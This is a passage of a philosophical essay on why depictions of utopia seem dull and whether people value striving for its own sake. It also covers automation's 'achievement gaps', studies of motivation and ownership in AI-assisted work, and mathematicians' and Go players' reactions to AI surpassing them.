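Descriptions of single features scored much higher than descriptions of whole worlds. Karnofsky reports in *Visualizing Utopia* that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all averaged 4.5 or more.

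People may like a utopia less than its individual features only because a longer description gives them more to object to. Suppose a utopia has ten features, and a reader has a 90% chance of liking each one, independently of the others. The chance that the reader likes all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. So a world made entirely of popular features could still put off most readers, even if none of them found it flat.

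Averages also hide disagreement. If half the respondents gave a utopia 5 and the other half gave it 2, it would average 3.5, even though half of them loved it. The most popular description included the claim that everyone in that utopia feels happy and fulfilled, so its score partly reflects whether respondents believed that.

### When the relief wears off

Orwell's own explanation is that people can imagine happiness only as relief from effort or pain. He compares the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache. If he is right, people with different troubles should imagine different paradises, and he thinks they do. Overworked peasants pictured heaven as endless rest. Medieval songs about spring were so cheerful because spring brought fresh meat and green vegetables after months of salt pork. A paradise won't appeal to readers who don't have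 the trouble it relieves, just as a feast won't appeal to someone who has just had lunch.

Karnofsky's results fit Orwell's explanation, since the end of hunger, violence or discrimination would be a relief. But they also fit the simpler idea that people like a change that leaves the rest of their lives unchanged. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking about an addition that relieves nothing, such as a new kind of music as good as any that exists. If Orwell is right, people should be lukewarm about it.

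In *31 Laws of Fun*, Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly advises writers to imagine a typical day for someone who has been getting used to utopia for a while. Gold streets and no more work sound wonderful to a tired peasant, but two months later he might not be having so much fun.

Psychologists use the word "adaptation" for getting used to things. In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman found that 22 lottery winners were not significantly happier than 22 people who hadn't won, and took less pleasure in everyday things like eating breakfast or talking to a friend. The study was tiny, though, and Lindqvist's much larger Swedish survey found that winners had a small, lasting gain in life satisfaction. People seem to get used to some improvements much more than others.

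Adaptation isn't a reason to prefer striving to ease, because people get used to success too. A climber's joy at reaching the summit fades, just as the peasant's joy at putting down his spade does. Fading joy also doesn't show that an improvement was worthless. Someone who hasn't had toothache for years isn't thrilled to be without it, but would be worse off if it came back.

Schopenhauer thinks every satisfaction is only the end of some pain or want, so people whose wants vanished immediately would have nothing left except boredom. This is hard to believe, because someone who hears a good song through an open window can enjoy it without having wanted to hear any music. Schopenhauer could reply that she must have been slightly bored beforehand, but then it is unclear what example could count against him. Even if he is right, striving would have no final value. It would be useful because it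 keeps people supplied with wants and prevents boredom, which is a version of the psychological reading.

### What stories need

Most people know paradise only from stories, and stories need conflict. Readers enjoy novels about wars and murders that they would hate to live through, while a friend's account of a perfect holiday soon becomes tedious. Karnofsky suggests that the most successful utopias in recent fiction are probably *Star Trek* and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, and in both, most of the action happens where an advanced civilisation meets a hostile one.

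If this is why paradise sounds dull, we can infer little about a resident's life from a reader's boredom. Yudkowsky distinguishes stories from real life when he discusses pain. He leaves open whether a real society should abolish pain completely, but says that a story must contain some.

Karnofsky thinks poor entertainment is only part of the problem. He felt the same unease when he read an encyclopedia's summary of B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*. People in the novel's community work about four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, music, chess and tennis. He agreed that each sentence of the summary sounded like an improvement on life today, but he pictured fake smiles everywhere, and people playing tennis half-heartedly while wondering what it was all for.

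A short summary could make almost anyone's life sound flat. Suppose someone tells us that a woman works part-time, sees her friends, sleeps well and plays tennis on Thursdays. We wouldn't guess that she has spent two years trying to beat one particular opponent, or that she lies awake laughing at something her sister said. Before concluding that utopia itself is flat, we would need to know how an equally brief description of a good life in our own world sounds.

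Stories can also be interesting without anybody being in need. In *Utopia links*, Karnofsky recommends television programmes about baking contests, choirs and football teams to anyone who wants a sense of what a good future could be like. Hardly anything in them depends on violence or poverty, but viewers still care who wins. So audiences can like conflict in a story without wanting hunger or danger in it. The people in these programmes do strive, but viewers can enjoy watching them without wanting to strive themselves.

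James came to suspect that he had made this kind of mistake. On the train to Buffalo after leaving Chautauqua, he saw a man working high on an iron building and decided that he had been looking at life "with the eyes of a remote spectator". He had longed for the heroism of books and statues and had overlooked the courage of miners, firemen and railway workers. Later in the same book he adds that people at Chautauqua surely had inner struggles that a visitor couldn't see. If so, the resort may have lacked only visible struggle.

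### Too strange, too uniform or too small

Karnofsky thinks utopias also sound homogeneous and alien. A writer who wants to make a perfect world vivid has to say what people do all day, but any one way of life appeals to only a small fraction of readers. For example, someone who hates tennis won't be tempted by *Walden Two*. When a writer has everybody live the same way, that way of life starts to sound compulsory, which may be why so many utopias feel totalitarian.

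Writers can avoid this by describing only the freedom to choose, as Karnofsky's most popular utopia did. Nozick did much the same in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where people can leave any community they dislike and start another. But readers then have nothing to picture, so Karnofsky thinks such worlds aren't very compelling either.

People also dislike worlds that are too different from their own. Karnofsky suspects that our world would have sounded horrible to most people a thousand years ago, though he thinks it is much better than theirs. His example is sex, which many people now treat almost as casually as the characters in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* do. This would have appalled earlier generations, but the change happened gradually, and people who prefer monogamy can still have it. People who lived through such changes one at a time might well approve of a society they would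 have rejected on first hearing about it.

*Brave New World* is often quoted as proof that people need hardship, but the society Huxley describes lacks more than hardship. The state breeds and raises the children, nobody falls in love, and everybody thinks alike. When the Controller offers comfort, a character called the Savage says he wants poetry, danger, freedom and sin instead. The Controller replies that the Savage is claiming the right to be unhappy, and to have cancer, hunger and typhoid, and the Savage claims them all. A reader who sides with him may be objecting to any of these features of the society. To learn whether readers miss hardship, we would need a version of the novel in which people are equally comfortable but can marry, argue and read Shakespeare.

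Another possibility is that paradise sounds flat because we can't describe the best parts of it. Bostrom once imagined apes discussing whether to evolve into humans and listing, as an advantage, that they could have a lot of bananas. They couldn't have known about music or mathematics. If the best possible lives are as far beyond ours as ours are beyond an ape's, our descriptions will leave out what is best about them, and might sound flat even if the lives themselves would not be.

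None of this has much to do with striving. A utopia full of strenuous activity could be just as uniform, strange or small as one where people lie in the sun. Most readers would be as reluctant to join a society where everybody climbs mountains as one where everybody sings hymns.

### Nothing left to finish

Chautauqua reminded James of a crew resting on its oars. He admired people who leave a success behind to pursue something harder, but at Chautauqua he saw only people who had already reached their goals.

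The philosopher Kieran Setiya explains in *Midlife* (2017) why achieving a goal can feel empty. He calls an activity "telic" if it aims at an end point, and "atelic" if it doesn't. Walking home is telic because it is over when you get there, whereas going for a walk is atelic because you can stop but there is nothing to complete. Someone who cares mainly about telic activities loses something that gave her life meaning each time she succeeds. A novelist who lives for her book has to find something else to live for once she has finished it. A utopia in which people have finished everything could feel flat to a reader for the same reason.

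Setiya's remedy is to care more about atelic activities, which have no end point. The gardener can care about gardening as well as about this year's crop, and gardening doesn't end with the harvest. Atelic activities don't have to be difficult. An evening with friends is also atelic, and it takes no effort if they are good friends. So Setiya gives people a reason to value doing things, whether or not those things are hard, rather than a reason to value striving for its own sake.

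His distinction also can't explain every dull paradise. Orwell cites Voltaire's description of a king and his mistress who are always happy in a round of feasting, drinking, hunting and making love, and asks who wouldn't be sick of this after a few weeks. Yet feasting and love-making have no end point, so the couple can't complete them and be left with nothing to do. Their life may be dull because it has too little variety.

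Bernard Williams thought that variety would eventually run out for anyone. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), he discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play who has taken an elixir that has kept her at age 42 for 300 years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything, and finally refuses to take any more of it. Williams argues that everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of 42 with her character had already happened to her. She might escape boredom by becoming a very different person, but then it is unclear why she should look forward to that person's life as her own.

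John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that some pleasures don't wear out. People may do certain things only once, such as climbing a mountain to prove to themselves that they can. But they keep returning to good food, music, sex and prayer, and don't tire of them if they leave enough time in between. This seems right for a human lifetime, though nobody knows whether it would hold for ten thousand years. Williams also seems to underestimate how much people can change and still look forward to their future. A child of six will care about very different things at 40, but has reason to want to live that long.

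Even if Williams is right that living too long would become tedious, striving wouldn't prevent it. Elina Makropulos would presumably tire of climbing mountains too. His argument also can't explain why Chautauqua seemed flat to James, who stayed only a week and expected to live a normal lifespan.

### Whether striving is what is missing

Paradise may sound flat because it really does lack something good, though the missing thing may not be striving. Orwell thought it was brotherhood. He said people die in civil wars because they want a world where human beings love one another, not because they want central heating. Karnofsky mentions humour, which often makes fun of somebody, and the friendships people form when they get through difficulties together. In *Utopia links* he also quotes a more cynical suggestion from the blog Overcoming Bias, that people say they want peace and equality but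 really crave fights in which they can rise above others. On that view, utopia is dull because there is nobody to beat, and people value striving for the status it brings.

In his final view, James comes closest to saying that striving is what is missing. After praising the labourers, he decided that hard work was not enough to make a life significant. He quoted Walter Wyckoff, who had taken an unskilled job demolishing buildings. Wyckoff and the other men took no pride in the work and longed only for the signal to stop. James concluded that a significant life needs an ideal as well as effort. Chautauqua, as he first saw it, had plenty of ideals but hardly any effort. The demolition gang worked hard but, as far as anyone could tell, had no ideals, except for Wyckoff, who wanted to understand how such men lived.

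This resembles the conditional reading, with the ideal in place of the worthwhile goal. But James is explaining what makes outsiders admire a life. He says someone who has ideals but never exerts himself may still have an inner joy, which is his private affair. We could agree about which lives deserve admiration and still think the holidaymakers at Chautauqua were better off than Wyckoff.

Karnofsky's *Visualizing Utopia* unintentionally provides slight evidence against the idea that striving is what readers miss. It describes two worlds in which nobody has to work, but many people compete to create popular art, games and science. The worlds differ mainly in temperament. In one, people suffer from jealousy and disappointment much as we do. In the other, meditation has made them calmer, so they mind failure less and look down on each other less. Karnofsky finds the calmer world somewhat duller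 and more alien. Its people have the same careers and ambitions, so he seems to miss the distress of the first world.

A defender of striving could reply that someone has an ambition only if failing at it can hurt. If a footballer feels nothing when he misses a penalty, we may doubt that he was really trying to score. This is a fair point about complete indifference, but Karnofsky's people still suffer, just less than we do. Many good athletes get over a defeat by the next morning and train as hard as ever.

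### A fairer test

The explanations predict different things about how writers could make paradise more attractive, so researchers could test them by changing the descriptions.

| Why paradise sounds flat | What should make it more attractive | Would this show that people value striving for its own sake? |
|---|---|---|
| Relief fades | Reading about it while tired, ill or hungry | No |
| Stories need conflict | Judging it as a life to live and not as a story | No |
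| It is strange or uniform | Changing one thing at a time, or letting readers choose | No |
| Residents have finished everything | Giving them projects that are still under way | Only if the projects are hard, and matter apart from the pleasure and structure they bring |
| Life goes on for ever | Giving residents a normal lifespan | No |
| Nobody can win | Letting the reader come out on top | No, it would suggest that people want status |
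| Striving is missing | Adding effort and changing nothing else | Yes |

Researchers could begin by asking people to rate two texts about a utopia, one summarising the world and the other describing a day in it. As Yudkowsky advises, the day would be an ordinary one for somebody who has lived there for years. The same writer would produce a second pair of texts, of the same length, about our own world and a comfortable person's day in it. If people rated both days well and both summaries badly, the flatness would come from the summarising. If they liked the day in our world but not the day in utopia, the problem would be with the utopia itself.

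The next step would be to vary the effort. In one version, a woman spends a year building a boat, which takes all her skill. In the other, she receives an identical boat and spends the year sailing it with friends. Both versions would include the same quarrel with her brother, so that neither made a better story. She would enjoy the year equally in both, and people would think equally well of her. Readers would then say which year they would rather live through, not which woman they admired, because participants in Celniker's studies admired effort even when it was useless. In a third version, she would build the boat for islanders who need it to fetch their doctor. This could show whether readers want striving in general or only striving for something that matters.

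If most readers chose to build the boat, that would be better evidence that people value striving for its own sake than dull descriptions of paradise are. But those readers might still be imagining that building it would feel better than the story said. Some of Weijers's students ignored parts of Nozick's story in the same way, and people who have always had to work for what they own may find it hard to believe that a year of sailing would never get boring.

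## What people lose when machines do the work better

In the story of the two boats, a gift replaces a year's work. Automation does the same in real life, but often a machine takes over only part of a job and a person still does the rest. How much the worker loses depends on which part the machine takes over.

### Four conditions for achievement

The philosophers Danaher and Nyholm, in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, judge an achievement by four things: how valuable the output is, how far the person, rather than luck, produced it, how much effort or sacrifice it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. They weigh the four together, so someone who runs a marathon at gunpoint has still achieved something. Earlier effort counts too. A professional runner may find the race easier than a beginner does, but she has spent years training for it. Arbitrary effort or sacrifice doesn't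 count, so a worker can't make up for a machine's help by making the rest of his job needlessly hard.

When a machine takes over a whole job, the worker can no longer achieve anything in it. Danaher and Nyholm are more interested in people who still work alongside machines. Some supervise, like engineers who design a car that robots then build. Some maintain the machines, and others follow a machine's instructions, like Amazon warehouse workers who collect goods along a route an algorithm planned.

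| Condition | A machine takes the whole job | The worker follows a machine's orders | The worker supervises the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable output | Fails | Weaker, because the creative work has gone to the machine | Mostly holds |
| The worker's own contribution | Fails | Weaker, because the worker only carries out the plan | Holds for the design, but not for what the machine works out by itself |
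| Cost or effort | Fails | Less planning, though the physical work may be as hard as ever | Lower |
| Voluntariness | Doesn't arise | Much as before | Much as before |

Machines don't always make work easier. Uber's app finds passengers and plans routes, but drivers may have to work longer hours to earn a decent wage. Danaher and Nyholm argue that these extra hours don't add to the drivers' achievement, because drivers work them to make up for low pay and spend them on a less valuable task.

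They think even supervisors can lose something. Their example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go. It found moves that surprised its programmers, who therefore can't take credit for them. But the programmers could never have found those moves, so AlphaGo took no achievement away from them, and building it was a considerable achievement of another kind. A supervisor loses more if she used to do the work herself, like an architect who now only approves a program's drawings.

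Danaher and Nyholm call these losses "achievement gaps", by analogy with the "responsibility gap" that opens when a machine does harm and nobody seems to be to blame. The analogy is loose, because people look for someone to blame after a fatal accident with a driverless car, and may find nobody, but hardly anyone looks for a welder to praise when robots build a car. The welder has still lost an opportunity, which can be a real loss even if nobody wonders whom to praise.

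### Sharing achievement, moving it, or losing autonomy

One reply is that people could share achievements with others, and with machines, instead of losing them. Danaher and Nyholm point out that many of the greatest human achievements were collective. A band's road crew could see the concert as partly theirs, although they don't perform in it. But Danaher and Nyholm doubt this will console workers whose part has become marginal, unless the result still depends on what those workers do. Their doubt seems right, because hundreds of masons could share the credit for a cathedral when each of them did skilled work, but someone who only presses a button while a machine does all the skilled work can claim little credit for the result.

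People could also find other things to achieve. In a factory where machines make the furniture, workers might carve their own designs into the finished tables, and customers might pay extra for them. People might also turn to sport, art and family projects. Danaher and Nyholm suggest that this may be the ultimate solution, and it would improve the one condition that automation mostly doesn't affect, which is whether people choose their work freely. Few people do while they need the wages, but if machines freed them from that need, they could choose their own goals. But machines might take over those other activities too.

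A different reply is that workers miss autonomy more than achievement. Fetching boxes was never much of an achievement, even when warehouse workers planned their own routes. Now an algorithm plans the routes, and workers no longer decide anything and may be reprimanded if they try. Suppose the firm offered a worker a choice between heavier boxes on the algorithm's route and the same boxes on a route he planned himself. The heavier boxes would make his job more difficult, but he would surely prefer to plan his own route.

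This reply explains the warehouse worker's loss better than the architect's. The architect still makes the decisions and can reject any drawing she dislikes, so if she misses drawing, she misses using her skill.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

Moving achievement elsewhere works only if people still have some reason to do things themselves. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* describes two stages in which those reasons could disappear. In the first, "shallow redundancy", machines do all the jobs, but people still have plenty to do. A man might run to stay healthy, study French to talk to his wife's parents, and bring up his daughter because somebody has to.

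In "deep redundancy", technology removes these reasons as well. A drug gives the man a runner's heart and muscles. A device writes French into his brain. A robot looks after his daughter with more patience and skill than he has. He can still run, study and read to her, but he no longer needs to do so to get the benefits.

The argument has to be applied to each activity separately, because an activity loses its practical point only when people have an easier way to get everything they did it for. It works well for exercise if the man runs only for his health. It is less clear for study, because he may want to understand how French works as well as speak it, though a sufficiently advanced device might supply that understanding too.

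Raising children is the hardest case for the argument. A good nanny may already be better than a father at cooking, games and bedtime stories, but she doesn't make him redundant, because his daughter wants him. Engineers might be able to change the girl to be just as happy with a robot, but her father would have a reason to refuse, since he wants her to love him and not merely to be content. So deep redundancy seems to threaten the value of skills more than the value of relationships.

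Deep redundancy also takes away only the practical reasons for doing something. The drug changes nothing for the man if he loves running itself, but if he needs his effort to be useful, none of his hobbies will satisfy him. Bostrom proposes remedies for people with that need, but they would first have to find out whether they have it, which most people have never had to do.

### Motivation and ownership after AI help

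Nobody lives with deep redundancy yet, but many people already use AI for tasks they used to do alone. Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues studied how this affects motivation in four experiments with 3,500 people, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. According to *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025), the participants did ordinary office tasks, such as writing an email or a subordinate's performance review. Some used ChatGPT for their first task, then did a second without it, while others did both alone. People who had used ChatGPT reported an 11% drop in intrinsic motivation and a 20% rise in boredom.

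The researchers think people felt less connected to their work because they weren't fully in charge of the result. But that would more naturally make them bored with the task they did with ChatGPT than with the one they did alone. Contrast explains the boredom at least as well, since writing an email may feel like more of a chore just after watching a program write one in seconds. If so, the experiments show people learning to find effort tedious, and are little evidence of whether they valued it before.

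Other research looks at whether people feel that AI-assisted work is their own. *Does AI-assisted labor change how earnings are spent?* reports an experiment in which 179 people worked by hand, with help from AI, or with AI doing most of the work.

| Average rating | By hand | With AI's help | AI in their place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 5.62 | 5.18 | 3.02 |
| Sense of ownership | 6.01 | 4.99 | 2.65 |

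When AI only helped, ratings of effort fell by about 0.4 points and ratings of ownership fell by 1.0. If the two ratings are comparable, people seem to have judged how much the work was theirs by how much of it came from them, as well as by how hard they had worked.

In *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration*, students said they felt little ownership of an assignment when they handed it over to AI. They still felt ownership when they set the goals, judged what the AI produced, revised it in their own words and could explain the result. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports that people who were passive during the early, creative stage of writing could be less satisfied and produce worse work. The best writers may suffer most, perhaps because they have the most skill to leave unused.

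These studies better support the view that people want to be the author of their work than the view that they want it to be hard. A student who sets the goals for an essay and revises the machine's draft saves a lot of effort and still thinks of the essay as hers.

Employees seem to want an active part too. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites studies in which employees found their work more satisfying and meaningful when they worked directly with AI as a teammate, took part in decisions and stayed accountable for the results. Lee, Yin and Jia conclude that the psychological effects depend on how people fit AI into their work, and that active use may preserve their sense of agency and competence. This is encouraging as long as people have something useful to contribute. They did in these studies, because the AI of the time wrote emails and essays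 that a person could still improve.

### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematicians have had less time to find a role beside AI. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They covered 372 groups of results, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems and withdrew three proofs within four days.

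On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checking programs the next day and found every step valid.

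Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, cried so hard on the night of the October release that he woke his daughter. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have solved every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. He already had the highest honour in mathematics, so he probably wasn't crying mainly about his own career.

As a young man, he tried repeatedly to prove a conjecture about percolation, the study of how connected paths form in random networks. By his account in 新智元's *菲尔兹奖得主深夜痛哭，吵醒女儿！数学家的体面，被AI一夜撕碎* (2026), he never succeeded, but he met one of his main collaborators through a simpler version of the problem, began working with another on a related problem, and later used his failed ideas to make other discoveries. He compares open problems to lighthouses because people steer by them and meet each other on the way.

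Duminil-Copin's story is a good example of what Bradford would call a failure worth having. But he praises the failure for what it led to, including friends, skills and other theorems. So his story shows that striving is very useful as a means, but it doesn't show that striving is an end in itself.

Tasmin Chu, who is early in her career, comes closer to valuing striving for itself. She said she grieved for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on a percolation problem, not for the answer. She could still think about the problem without reading OpenAI's paper, but this doesn't console her, which suggests that she wanted to think about a question nobody had answered. Lederman argues that being first matters less than it seems, but some mathematicians evidently care a great deal that the question is open. It is also hard to avoid finding out whether a famous conjecture is true,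 and the mathematician Terence Tao has said that one can't unhear a spoiler.

Chu also had to rewrite a grant proposal due the following week, so she was grieving and worrying about money at the same time. The same mix appears in many of the reactions in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), which the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts collected within days of the release. Many of the writers were also angry with OpenAI. Henry Wilton complained that it had named no authors, submitted nothing to journals and given no figures on how often the model failed. Mathematicians would have been much less angry if a colleague had solved the same problems one at a time, but some might still have felt the loss. The collection also probably leaves out people who felt little about the release, because they were less likely to write in.

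*Maths et IA*, an article in the French magazine Revue21, attributes mathematicians' distress over AI partly to wounded pride. It borrows the philosopher Günther Anders's idea of "Promethean shame", the humiliation of watching our own inventions outdo us. It adds that mathematicians also fear for a subject they have loved since childhood.

Some mathematicians say the machines haven't achieved the purpose of mathematics. Nicholas Williams wrote that its goal must always be human understanding. Matt Zaremsky, whose group had spent four years on one of the conjectures, compared OpenAI to a company that blows up an archaeological dig, hands over the dinosaur bones and drives off. Dynamite would spoil the pleasure of digging and also destroy whatever careful digging might have revealed. In The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, Tao compares the Riemann proof to strip-mining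 and says that mathematicians have learned almost nothing from it.

If Tao is right, mathematicians still have valuable work making sense of such proofs. They would supervise or explain instead of discovering, and might still achieve a lot. But this work would last only until an AI could explain the proofs better than they can.

The mathematician Roman Sauer was stunned to see his favourite technique, which he and others had used in two papers, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. If people can share achievements, some of the credit for those solutions is his. Sauer himself drew a different lesson. He concluded that mathematicians should take a much broader view of what a mathematician does, rather than retreat to whatever still seems uniquely human.

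Alpöge, who was more involved in an AI proof than almost anyone, also had mixed feelings. TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem* quotes him on the loss of "a principal guiding light", though he believes something far greater is beginning. He says Claude far outpaced him near the end. His admission of loss is more telling than his optimism, because he works for Anthropic, which made Claude, and so has reasons to sound hopeful.

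The most serious worry is about people who haven't started yet. Henry Bradford, a mathematician, not the philosopher of achievement, fears that bright young people will no longer have a reason to spend the years it takes to get good at mathematics. Wilton thinks open problems get their value from mathematicians, and that they provide a yardstick and long-term goals. If so, mathematicians could choose new problems and care about those. But it would be hard to find problems that stay open long enough for a student to learn from them.

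### Lee Sedol and the chess players

Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world championships at Go, lost 4–1 to AlphaGo in March 2016 and retired in November 2019. According to Danaher and Nyholm, he saw no point in going on, because even if he became number one he would no longer be at the top.

Garry Kasparov, by contrast, was world chess champion when he lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, and he kept playing professionally until 2005. A phone can now beat any grandmaster, yet the website Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022. Other Go professionals also kept competing, and they now train with programs stronger than AlphaGo was.

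Danaher and Nyholm open their paper with Lee, but their four conditions for achievement don't explain his despair. He could still win titles voluntarily, through his own skill and with great effort. They consider those titles neither good nor bad in themselves, so AlphaGo can't have made them less valuable. Bradford measures an achievement by the player's own effort and competence, and Dunkle by how hard other people would find it, so on their theories too, Lee's wins are no less of an achievement because a machine plays better. Lee lost the chance to be the best Go player, human or machine.

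Most chess players never had that chance. A club player has always known that thousands of people could beat her easily, so a program that can beat all of them hardly matters to her. In Nguyen's terms, she may be playing for the struggle, which she can still have as long as she finds an opponent of her own strength. Chess organisers help by banning computer assistance during games. Lee's reaction is typical at most of the few people in any field whose lives depend on being at the very top.

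Ambition can't fully explain why mathematicians are more distressed than chess players, though, because mathematicians who aren't at the top are distressed too. Another reason is that every chess game is new, so two friends can still play one tomorrow, however strong the programs get. Mathematicians all work on the same stock of problems, and once a machine has solved one, it is no longer open for anybody.

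Chess players don't need their wins to be useful. But a mathematician who wanted to find out whether a conjecture was true has no reason to keep working on it once she knows, just as a gardener who only wanted tomatoes has no reason to dig once they are delivered. She could treat the solved problem as a puzzle, like Suits's William Seeker, and some mathematicians probably will. But she would have to want the puzzle for itself, and she may have gone into mathematics to add to what people know.

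Upbringing may matter too. Today's young grandmasters learned chess from programs that could already beat everyone, so they never had to give up the hope of being better than a machine. Duminil-Copin was in the middle of his career when he lost, in one night, the goals that had guided his work. Students in 2030 might enjoy mathematics as chess players enjoy chess, or might not take it up at all. One sign that people value the striving itself would be if those with secure jobs and no grant to apply for still spent their evenings on theorems that a machine had already proved.

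## Ways an AI-built utopia could keep room for striving

If machines can prove every theorem and grow all the food, people who value striving will have to make room for it on purpose. On the survival reading, they have no reason to do so once everyone has food and safety. The other three readings all give people a reason to make room for striving, though not always in the same way.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone will need to make room for striving. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he points out that no technology can let everybody come first or control everyone else. Resources are also finite. Once an AI or a person can make copies that copy themselves, their numbers will grow until they run short of energy and space. Anyone who then wants to turn a mountain into candy will find that thousands of superintelligences want to use it for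 something else. They may often cooperate, but life would still have difficult and important goals.

He may be right, but this is a poor way to preserve striving. An ordinary person competing with superintelligences for land would lose. If she needed the land to live, she would again have to struggle to meet her basic needs. The other proposals assume somebody keeps this rivalry under control.

### Games and artificial purpose

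Bostrom recommends that a society where machines do all the jobs develop a "leisure culture" that teaches people to enjoy art, sport, nature, food and conversation. If machines also make hobbies unnecessary, he suggests "artificial purpose", which people create to have something to strive for. Hammerton explains that an AI could design challenges to match people's abilities at the time, so someone with a vastly improved memory might need a much bigger chessboard.

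John Danaher compares two futures in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). In the "Cyborg Utopia", people merge with machines to keep up with them, and may go on doing useful work. In the "Virtual Utopia", which he prefers, people leave that work to machines and devote themselves to games and other pursuits with little at stake. These pursuits can take place outside computer simulations, as when a woman makes chairs for the sake of the craft in a world with plenty of chairs.

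Games fully satisfy the unconditional reading. They also provide most of what people want under the psychological reading, including status, since players can rank one another. They satisfy the conditional reading only if fun or beauty can make a goal worth reaching when nobody needs it.

In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander doubts that sport would survive in Bostrom's utopia. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands how genes and training make people strong. If a computer could predict from a lifter's genes exactly how much she would lift after a year of the best possible training, only people with the very best genes would compete. Chance disruptions would then decide the winner, such as a lifter missing a session for his mother's funeral. If people had robot bodies, whoever could afford the best one would win. Organisers could ban unfair advantages, but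 would struggle to define them.

Perfect prediction would spoil the contest more than the striving. A computer may predict what a weightlifter will lift if she trains, but she still has to train, and the lifting is just as hard. She would lose the hope of surprising herself, though. Players could agree not to look at the predictions, much as chess organisers ban computer help. Some games might stay uncertain anyway, because a computer might not foresee which way a gust of wind will blow a baseball, as Alexander accepts.

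If people could redesign their bodies, contest organisers could give every competitor the same one, as some motor-racing series give every driver the same car. Or people could compete at designing bodies. Yudkowsky remarks that a race between robot cars is a purer contest between their designers than a footrace is between runners, because runners didn't design their own legs. But if people could edit their minds as easily as their bodies, it is unclear what a contest between them would test.

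### Wishes, promises and traditions

Some wishes require a particular person, however capable machines become. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom is asked which human activities would last, and he names relationships as one of the likelier sources of purpose. If a robot took a mother's place and nobody could tell the difference, her son would still have lost his relationship with her. Bostrom adds that people may want a human priest, prostitute or politician even if a machine could do everything the human does.

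People could also create such wishes for each other. In one of Bostrom's schemes, as Alexander describes it, a woman pledges to be sad unless a man climbs Everest, using technology to make herself sad if she can't do it unaided. The man can then make a real difference by climbing. She agrees because she makes a difference too, by giving him a purpose. Alexander finds the scheme gimmicky and suggests that playing in a competition your community cares about, like the World Cup, would be a more natural version.

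The pledge is circular. The friend wants the climber to climb only so that he has a purpose, and he climbs only because she wants him to. If they both noticed this, they could call it off and be no worse off. A request for a hand-knitted scarf can avoid this problem, because a father may want to wear something his daughter made, and no machine can supply that. But if he asked for the scarf only to keep her busy, his request would be as circular as the pledge.

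Bostrom also suggests religious rituals, because a robot can't fast on someone's behalf on Yom Kippur. An atheist could honour the wishes of the dead, such as a hard-working grandmother's wish that her descendants remember her. Alexander worries that superintelligent people would find out which religion, if any, is true. Rituals would lose their point if none were, and going to church might feel like a bureaucratic chore if one were. Honouring the grandmother's wish would still make sense, because it doesn't depend on any religion being true.

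These wishes suit the conditional reading better than games do, because somebody wants the result. But they give people a way to be needed more reliably than they give them something to strive for. A man in hospital may want a visit from his oldest friend, and visiting him isn't difficult. *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* accepts Danaher's claim that automation leaves an achievement gap but rejects game-like virtual realities as an adequate substitute. It instead recommends various kinds of social work, along with more passive ways of relating to meaningful things. Machines could still take over some social work, since an old woman may want a person to talk to but prefer a robot to help her in the bath.

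### Places where failure is real

Bostrom briefly mentions zones where the machines would not help anyone. Alexander likes this idea best and takes it further. A climber who fell into a crevasse in such a zone could die. A farming community could live without machines and go hungry if its corn failed. Someone could live as Napoleon in a simulation, with little or no memory of utopia.

Suppose the climber lies in the crevasse with a broken leg and shouts that she regrets her choice. If the machines always rescue climbers, she was never in much danger, and everyone who climbs there knows it. But if they never do, the people who run the zone are letting her die so that other people's climbs feel meaningful. Alexander suggests agreeing on a safe word beforehand, but wonders whether the law should also allow zones without one.

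People must be able to fail if they are to strive, but they don't need to risk death, so there seems to be little reason to allow deaths. Climbers in the Alps can already call a helicopter, and most of them don't think this makes the mountains pointless. The machines could save a climber's life, end her climb and keep her off the mountain for five years. She would still have failed at something she cared about.

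The farmer's household needs the corn, which seems to satisfy the conditional reading, but only because she chose to leave the outside world, where food is free. Like Suits's runner who leaves home late on purpose, she has invented a game, though one with a harsher penalty. Her work would meet a more genuine need if she had children there, since they wouldn't have chosen to live without help. But she would have created that need by putting them at risk of hunger, and few people would accept that as a way to give a parent's life meaning.

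Forgetting utopia doesn't solve this problem. Someone who lives as Napoleon in a simulation may feel that France needs him, but he would be mistaken, just as people in Nozick's experience machine are mistaken when they think they have written a novel. The other people in the simulation are a problem too. If Napoleon's soldiers are conscious, they suffer and die for a stranger's benefit, and if they aren't, nobody gains anything from his victories.

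### Hard problems without the drudgery

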